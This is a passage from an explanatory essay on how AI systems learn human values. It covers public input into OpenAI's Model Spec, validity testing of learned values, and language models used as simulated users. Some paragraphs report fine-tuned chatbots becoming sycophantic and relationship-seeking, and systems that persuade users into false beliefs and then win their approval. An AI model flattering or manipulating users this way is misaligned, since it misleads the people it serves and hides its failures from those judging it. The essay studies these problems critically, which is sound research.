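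The lower figures also give reason to question OpenAI's earlier result, which used rankings from the same participants. The Model Spec Ranker agreed with people about 80 percent of the time, while criteria that these people wrote and rated themselves matched their combined ranking only about 60 percent of the time. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but it would be odd if OpenAI's rules captured people's preferences that much better than their own criteria did. The ranker's agreement with people may instead come from general knowledge of what people like, which a sum of ratings doesn't include.

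### The cost of removing conflicts

The core version, which drops the conflicting criteria, predicted the crowd's average ranking as well as the full version did. But averaging removes most of the influence of people with minority views, so a test of how well the core criteria predict those people's choices might give a different result.

In some of the published examples, the core version leaves out criteria that the full version includes. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Its full version includes criteria to stick to the economic advantages and add no moral or religious commentary unless the user asks, to discuss gender equality, and to explain the Islamic context. The core version keeps the criterion about gender equality and drops the other two, so a reader of the core list would not learn that participants had disagreed about what belonged in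 the answer.

In another example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the core criteria, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would regard that affirmation as an opinion, so the method didn't remove every conflict. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they describe CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis.

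Used that way, the criteria are more informative than a thumbs-up, because a developer can see which criterion a reply failed, and a critic who rejects that criterion can remove it and recalculate the score. If OpenAI instead trained a model to maximize the core score, the model would learn one side of many disputes, and OpenAI would have no record of the other side unless it also kept the full version.

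### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI published a major revision of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organize the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also removes much of the detailed style guidance.

It says more than earlier versions about how a model should learn what a particular user wants. A new section explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions. In his newsletter thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions and quotes a passage that warns models against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model may point out that the user could regret a choice and help her reflect, but it shouldn't treat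 its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. If the nursing applicant asks for all twelve faults tonight, the assistant can suggest starting with two, but it should give her all twelve if she insists.

It is unclear whether public input played any part in the revision. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* begins by saying that the company made the revision because models, as they take more consequential actions, need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. CNA's report on the revision doesn't mention public consultation.

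The public may still have influenced the five values. OpenAI had said in March 2026 that public feedback, through forms, published criticism and deliberate consultation, had led to many changes since the first version. When it announced the February 2025 version, it also said that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some changes. The public's influence is easier to trace in the August 2025 survey, because people can compare what participants wanted with what OpenAI changed. To show that the public influenced the five values, OpenAI would have to publish a similar account of how it chose them.

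The choice of values was substantive. Mowshowitz notes that "love humanity" and "be curious" used to have their own sections and now have a smaller place, and he objects to treating them as matters of style. A thousand members of the public might have agreed with him or with OpenAI, but somebody first had to decide that these values were matters of style, and such decisions determine what a later survey will ask about.

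### Who holds the final decision

OpenAI makes the final decision about the Model Spec. Any employee can comment or propose changes, but "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves updates, by which OpenAI means people from areas such as research, safety, policy and legal affairs. They don't have to accept what the public wants, and the applicant and her husband, who also have a stake in the rules, have no vote.

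OpenAI has good reasons to keep a veto. A sample of 1,000 English readers can't represent everyone the product affects, and participants may approve of something that harms people outside the survey. Some proposals are illegal or technically impossible, and others carry risks that appear only when millions of people use a feature. OpenAI also has to answer for the results, since nobody could hold participants responsible if a rule they liked helped someone manipulate an election.

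But OpenAI has its own interests. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate", so a review of what is too risky will include risks to OpenAI. Besides controlling the last step, the company chose the prompts, generated the replies and built the ranker. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that are higher in the chain of command. Participants therefore had little chance of changing whose instructions take priority, though they could influence a default about political speeches.

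Birhane and colleagues' warning about participation without power therefore applies more here than to the food charity, where stakeholders' models ranked the recipients directly. Anthropic's participants had more control over the text than OpenAI's, since their votes largely determined the principles, but those principles governed an experimental model. OpenAI's participants influenced a document that governs a commercial product, but only where OpenAI agreed with them. Their answers can still improve the rules, and publishing the suggestions OpenAI rejected lets outsiders criticize those decisions, but neither gives participants authority over the company.

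One of OpenAI's reasons for the veto was that the survey's participants hadn't considered mass political targeting. Nobody had asked them to, which is a reason to consult people differently. OpenAI's employees debate the Spec, and the company reports that they can often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. Members of the public might also reach consensus this way. Huang and colleagues point to citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries, in which people discuss the arguments on an issue, and suggest that letting participants deliberate could produce a more considered public view.

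Such a body could also have binding power. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, has proposed using assemblies of people chosen by lot for contentious decisions at technology platforms. A company could promise in advance to adopt an assembly's decision on a defined question, such as whether adults may ask for erotica and with what safeguards. Choosing people by lot avoids the problem of low turnout in open votes. Facebook once let its users vote on policy changes, but the result bound the company only if 30 percent of them took part. In the last vote, in 2012, fewer than 1 percent did.

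A binding assembly would still face Baum's question of whose views count. An American assembly would have a weak claim to set rules for users in Kenya, and a global one would need translators, money and a way to settle deep disagreements about sex and religion. Whoever writes the assembly's question and chooses its expert witnesses could steer the outcome, so the company would have to give up those tasks as well. Assemblies are also slow, while OpenAI revises the Spec whenever new products or problems require it.

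These difficulties are smallest for defaults, which are easy to reverse if they turn out badly. But a binding decision also matters least for defaults that users can change themselves. The applicant can already ask for blunter feedback. She has more need of a public decision on rules she can't override, but a company also has the best reasons to keep a veto over those rules. It could limit that veto to grounds announced in advance, such as illegality or a serious risk to other people, and let an independent panel decide whether those grounds apply in a particular case.

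## How learned values can be validated

Whether a company or a citizens' assembly sets a chatbot's rules, somebody has to check that the system has learned what people value. People can easily check a program that recognizes cats by looking at the photographs and counting its mistakes, but they have no record of the nursing applicant's true values to check a system against. Her choices, explanations and later regrets are all evidence of what she values, but any of them can mislead. Tzeng and Dignum list working out what "correct" alignment would look like among the challenges that researchers still face.

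### Values as something to measure

Social scientists have long measured things they can't observe directly, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends their methods to computer scientists. For example, researchers infer a person's socioeconomic status from her income, education and occupation, using assumptions about how these are related to it. A user's values also have to be inferred. If a reward model is trained on her choices between replies, its scores reflect how much she values kindness only if she chose the kinder replies for their kindness and not for their length.

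A measurement is *reliable* if it stays about the same when the thing being measured hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years of experience, whose effectiveness a statistical model rated at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. The kidney studies tested the reliability of people's choices by repeating questions. A reliable measurement can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five pounds too high, so developers also need to know whether the measurement is right.

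That second property is *validity*, which Jacobs and Wallach treat as a matter of degree. *Content validity* means that a measurement covers everything that belongs to the concept and nothing else. Income alone is a poor measure of status because an artist, for example, can earn little and still be wealthy. Similarly, scoring "supportive" replies only on their tone would miss whether they name the fault most likely to get the applicant rejected. If people disagree about what a word means, as Blair and colleagues' participants did about "respect", researchers should say which meaning they are measuring so that a dispute about values isn't mistaken for a technical one.

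Jacobs and Wallach use *construct validity* as the general term for whether measurements mean what researchers take them to mean. One check is whether different measures of the same thing agree. The values developers infer from the applicant's choices should roughly match what she says in an interview. They also shouldn't depend on things irrelevant to her, such as the order of the replies. Agreement is reassuring only if the measures don't share a flaw. For example, two models that predict crime from arrest records will tend to agree, but both will miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

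A measurement has *predictive validity* if it predicts something relevant that researchers didn't use to produce it, rather than just more data of the same kind. Some American health systems chose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients. One model selected a group that was only 18 percent Black. It could have predicted new patients' costs perfectly and still have chosen the wrong people. Likewise, correctly predicting the applicant's next hundred choices shows only that a reward model can predict choices. A test of predictive validity might check whether the model's scores also predict which advice she is still glad of in the spring.

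Some answers may not reflect preferences at all. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers, which suggests that they had no opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often do the same when they judge chatbots on questions of value. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, but the paper reports that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, which random error wouldn't do.

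Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks cannot detect when annotators interpret a question differently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will be perfectly consistent. To find such differences, researchers have to ask annotators what they meant or test statistically whether groups interpret the same question differently. Removing inconsistent annotators can also exclude the views of people who are torn between two values. Ghafouri and colleagues would therefore exclude or give less weight to answers that reflect no preference, but keep weak preferences and interpret them cautiously.

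### What each test can show

Developers can test learned values in six main ways:

| Test | What passing shows | What failing may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new choices by the same people | The model has found a pattern in their choices | The model is poor, or the people are inconsistent |
| Ask the same questions later | The answers are more than passing moods | People changed their minds or never had a settled view |
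| Ask people to endorse the stated values | They recognize themselves in the description | The description is wrong, or it is accurate and unflattering |
| Ask again after reflection or argument | The endorsement survives reasons against it | The first answer was hasty, or the argument was merely persuasive |
| Try new people and situations | The values carry over | Groups differ, or the values depend on context |
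| Have people judge the trained system | They like what it does, as far as they can see | Any step may be at fault, including the training |

Predicting people's choices is the easiest test to run, but also the easiest to overrate, because very different values can produce the same choices. Testing the learned values in new situations partly addresses this problem. The simulated driver's wrong weights worked well on familiar roads but would have failed on a new road that was fast and wasteful. Asking people to endorse a description of the learned values gives them a chance to reject it, but nearly everyone will accept a description as vague as "be respectful".

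The earlier cases differ greatly in which tests they ran:

| Case | New choices | Repeat answers | Endorsement | After reflection | New people or situations | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRDA, the reflective chat system | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kidney allocation | yes | yes | – | – | – | simulated |
| Food donations | yes | – | yes | partly | – | simulated |
| InstructGPT | yes | – | – | – | yes | yes |
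| GPT-4o update | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Moral graph | – | – | yes | partly | yes | – |
| Collective Constitutional AI | – | – | – | – | – | by other raters |
| CoVal | yes | – | – | – | yes | – |

"Partly" means people reconsidered their answers during the process, but nobody tested whether the final result survived counterarguments. Only the kidney researchers systematically repeated their questions, so in the other cases it is hard to tell a model's mistakes from people's inconsistency. For instance, CoVal's criteria predicted individual raters' choices a little over 60 percent of the time, which could be close to the best possible score or far below it.

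In a later experiment, people judged systems that had learned from ratings they had given. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated chatbots for the PRISM data set two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a small Llama model from Meta, and another was a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt. The researchers had fine-tuned the other two on everyone's PRISM ratings, and one of these also adapted to each person's own ratings.

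Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, so ratings from two years earlier were still useful. The model that adapted to individuals did only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's ratings. One of the four conversations was about emotional wellbeing, which the original study hadn't included, so it also tested transfer to a new subject.

The experiment also shows the limits of this kind of test. Fine-tuning made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in sessions that took 52 minutes on average, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits could be harmful over time. The result is good evidence that the models had learned what people like in a short conversation, but much weaker evidence that they had learned what people value.

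A system that passes validation may need to be tested again. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process, partly because using a system can change the values it is supposed to serve.

### A driving test for an agent

If people's values were already known, checking an agent against them could be surprisingly quick. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), Brown, Schneider and colleagues looked for the equivalent of a driving test, a short set of questions that any aligned agent passes and any misaligned agent fails. They count an agent as aligned if, in every situation *s*,

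$$V^*(s) - V(s) \le \varepsilon$$

Here *V*\* is the highest total reward any agent could expect from that situation, and *V* is the total this agent would get, both measured by the person's own reward function. If ε is 0, the agent has to act perfectly by her standards.

Their simplest example is an island on a grid. The person assigns 50 points to the green goal square, −1 to each white square of land and −50 to each blue square of water. The test has two questions, each of which asks the agent to choose between two paths:

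1. Would it rather go to the goal than visit more land squares?
2. Would it rather cross land than water?

An agent that answers both questions correctly will take a best route from every square. Its numbers don't have to match the person's. An agent that assigns 100, −2 and −100 passes because it prefers the same routes. An agent that assigns 0 to water fails the second question because it prefers swimming to walking.

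Two questions are enough because the agent's reward has only three weights, one for each color. Each answer rules out the weights that would have given the opposite answer. Well-chosen questions leave only weights that lead to the right behavior, so nobody needs to watch the agent on every square or know its exact weights.

This guarantee depends on three assumptions. The agent must be rational, meaning it always acts to maximize the same reward that it uses to answer the questions. The agent and the person must describe the world with the same features, here the colors of the squares, and add them up with fixed weights. And the person's reward function must be known and treated as correct. Without the first assumption, an agent could answer correctly and still walk into the water. A tester who can only watch an agent act also can't be certain about it, because it might act differently the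 next time it reaches the same square.

A chatbot doesn't meet the first two assumptions. It may not do what it says it would do, and nobody has a complete list of the features that make a reply good. But the third assumption is the most serious problem for value learning, because developers are trying to find out what the person's values are.

Brown and colleagues studied this harder case in a driving simulator. Their method infers a person's reward from her choices between pairs of trajectories, then uses a selection of those choices as the test. With a simulated person whose true reward the researchers knew, the best tests were 100 percent accurate. One of them used only six of the 100 questions she had answered. In a small pilot, a test built from real people's choices was 72 percent accurate.

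If the inferred reward is wrong, the test will certify the wrong agents. Suppose the applicant's choices on the evening of her rejection suggest that she cares more about reassurance than accuracy. A test based on those choices would pass an assistant that flatters her and fail one that tells her the truth. The test verifies whether an assistant matches the inferred reward, but it doesn't validate the reward itself. It could still be useful once people have settled on a reward by other means, since the same short test would work for every new agent.

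### Language models as stand-ins for users

Testing a system on real people is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to simulate users. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5) is the most thorough study of how closely such simulations match particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers then gave the language model different information about each person and had it predict that person's first set of answers.

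| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview and the other answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a sensible benchmark, since a simulation shouldn't have to match someone more closely than she matches herself. A simulation could still exceed it, because one that always gave her usual answer would agree with her more often than her own second answer does.

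Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92 percent, but this overstates the simulation's performance, because always giving the most common answer, with no information about the individual, scores 75 percent on the same scale. The best of these simulations covered two-thirds of the distance between that baseline and the person's own consistency. Nearly all of this substantial improvement came from what people had said about themselves, and demographic details added almost nothing.

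The simulations did much worse at predicting what people do when money is at stake. In five economic games with real payments, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone, which missed by 0.28. When people repeated the games, their own choices differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when incentives change.

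The simulated people's attitudes were also too predictable from their political ideology. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.38 in the best-informed simulations, and 0.57 in simulations based on demographics. Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, but they say that their findings don't establish that simulated people can or should replace real ones.

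Other studies are less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the answers given by digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those people's own answers. The twins were only modestly more accurate than a language model with no personal information. The questions and models differed from those in Park and colleagues' revised study, so the results aren't directly comparable. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested simulations that had only demographic information. They were no better than simple statistical methods at predicting individuals, and much worse at predicting values across cultures. In the simulations, identity also predicted attitudes far more strongly than it does in real people. Using more capable models didn't fix either problem.

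Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, used Claude Opus 4.6 to build AI twins of thousands of people who had answered its surveys in early 2026. The twins' results differed from the real survey results by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions, according to Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). The average error was larger for Black adults (15 points) than for white adults (12.5), and for Republicans (16) than for Democrats (14).

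On some questions, the twins' answers also lacked most of the disagreement found among real adults. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98 percent of the twins answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42 percent of real adults. The other adults chose the United States, said both benefit equally or weren't sure. A developer who relied on the twins would conclude that there was no minority to protect.

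Simulated respondents also failed to reflect a change in opinion. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), real approval of President Trump fell from 37 to 34 percent between January and April 2026, but approval among the simulated respondents was 46 percent both times. They are therefore a poor way to find out whether people's values have changed since a system learned them.

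Opinion polls are only an indirect guide to how well a model can judge a chatbot on someone's behalf. Kirk and colleagues tested this directly by having GPT-4o play each of their participants in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the right order overall, but on individual judgments they agreed with the real participants much less than those participants agreed with themselves. The simulated users also talked about different subjects, resembled one another too closely, and were more influenced by where a reply appeared on the screen.

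Two other studies found similar problems with practical tasks. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict if people would like the output of a personalized research assistant. The models did no better than always giving the more common answer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested AI agents that help users complete tasks. On tasks where the agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 31 percent of the time with real Americans. On tasks where they succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated users, they succeeded only 39 percent of the time with real ones. Because the simulations underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, developers can't correct the results by adding a fixed amount.

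Simulated users can still help developers try out a survey, compare models roughly or find obvious failures before involving real people, but they can't provide the final check on what a system has learned. If a language model is trained on human approval and a similar model plays the user, both may favor the same flattering reply. Their agreement would be no more informative than agreement between two crime models based on arrests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to a related case, language models that act as judges.

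### Who decides whether the values are right

People disagree about whether the success of value learning should be judged by the user's approval, expert opinion, outcomes or moral principles. Suppose an assistant learns to give gentle replies to an applicant who has been rejected three times, and she says this is just what she wanted. An admissions officer who reads the replies thinks they left out the most important fault in her application, and she is rejected again. A follower of Kant adds that misleading her was wrong whether or not it worked.

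The argument for using her own endorsement as the test is that the values are hers, so a system she rejects on reflection is unlikely to have learned them. But she endorses the replies partly because of her beliefs about admissions, which may be wrong.

Experts can correct such beliefs. The officer knows how schools read essays, but this doesn't make him an authority on how much disappointment she should risk or whether nursing is worth another year of her life. Ethicists seem better placed to judge questions like these, but Kim and colleagues pointed out that their intuitions can be biased too.

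Learned values can also be tested against outcomes, which are harder to dispute than opinions. Dewey thought that people test their aims by living with the results. But one applicant's rejection from nursing school is weak evidence that an assistant should have given her franker advice, because she might have been rejected anyway. Developers would need results from many applicants and would have to wait months for them. They would also have to decide which outcomes count, which is itself a value judgment. For example, they would have to decide how to rate an assistant that gets more people into nursing school but leaves them miserable.

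Of the four, only an independent moral argument can give grounds for rejecting values that people sincerely hold and are happy to live with. The majority at the Pennsylvania convention, for example, voted against Black suffrage. A system that had learned that majority's values accurately could have passed every test in the first table if only the majority took part, but acting on those values would still have been wrong. But moral arguments start from premises that other people reject, so somebody has to decide which arguments to accept.

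Much of the dispute comes from combining the question of what the applicant values with the question of whether the assistant should act on it. Validation in the strict sense answers only the first question. The best evidence is her informed endorsement, though experts and outcomes can correct factual mistakes behind it. The second question needs a moral argument, which agreement among users cannot replace. For example, a developer's report that 90 percent of users endorse a system does not show whom the system harms.

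### Shared mistakes and persuaded users

Even for the first question, endorsement can fail in a way that more data won't reveal. Jacobs and Wallach explain that the average of many ruler measurements approaches a person's true height, as long as the errors are equally likely to be too high or too low. Heights on dating websites don't work this way, because both men and women tend to exaggerate. The same is true of values. If *v* is what a kind of reply would be worth to applicants who knew all the facts, *b* is an error that they all share, and *e*ᵢ is each person's own random error, then the average rating from *N* applicants is

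$$v + b + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_N}{N}$$

The last term shrinks toward zero as more people answer, but *b* stays the same. Suppose gentle replies would be worth 4 out of 10 to applicants who knew how schools choose, but the actual applicants all rate them 3 points too high because they think schools care mostly about confidence. The average will be about 7 whether ten people answer or ten thousand. The applicants will give similar ratings next month, new applicants will agree with them, and discussing the replies may only make them more certain. A model trained on their ratings will predict their choices well, and they will like the resulting system. Developers need information from outside the group, such as admissions records, to discover the error.

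A system can also cause the shared error. Bob, whom a recommendation system turned into a conspiracy theorist, would endorse its choices afterward. Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave better ratings than average. When a system influences both what people want and how they judge it, they may approve of it because it serves them well or because it has persuaded them, and asking them again won't show which.

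Taking part in the design might have a similar effect. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that participation may lead people to place too much trust in agents that represent their preferences. Developers should therefore be careful about citing the satisfaction of people who helped build a system, which several of the earlier projects did, and should also ask people who had no part in building it.

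Developers can test for persuasion by comparing users with similar people who didn't use the system, as the experiment on X's feed did. A difference between the groups would show that the system changed people's views, but not whether the change was for the better, since good advice changes people's minds too. Developers can also show users the best arguments against the system's advice, from a source the system doesn't control.

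Researchers could test the applicant's assistant by giving gentle replies to a random half of a large group of applicants and frank replies to the other half. All the applicants would estimate their chances of admission and say whether they approved of the assistant. If the applicants given gentle replies approved more but overestimated their chances and got in less often, that would be evidence of a mistake that their approval had hidden. The researchers could then show the results to new applicants and ask which kind of reply they wanted.
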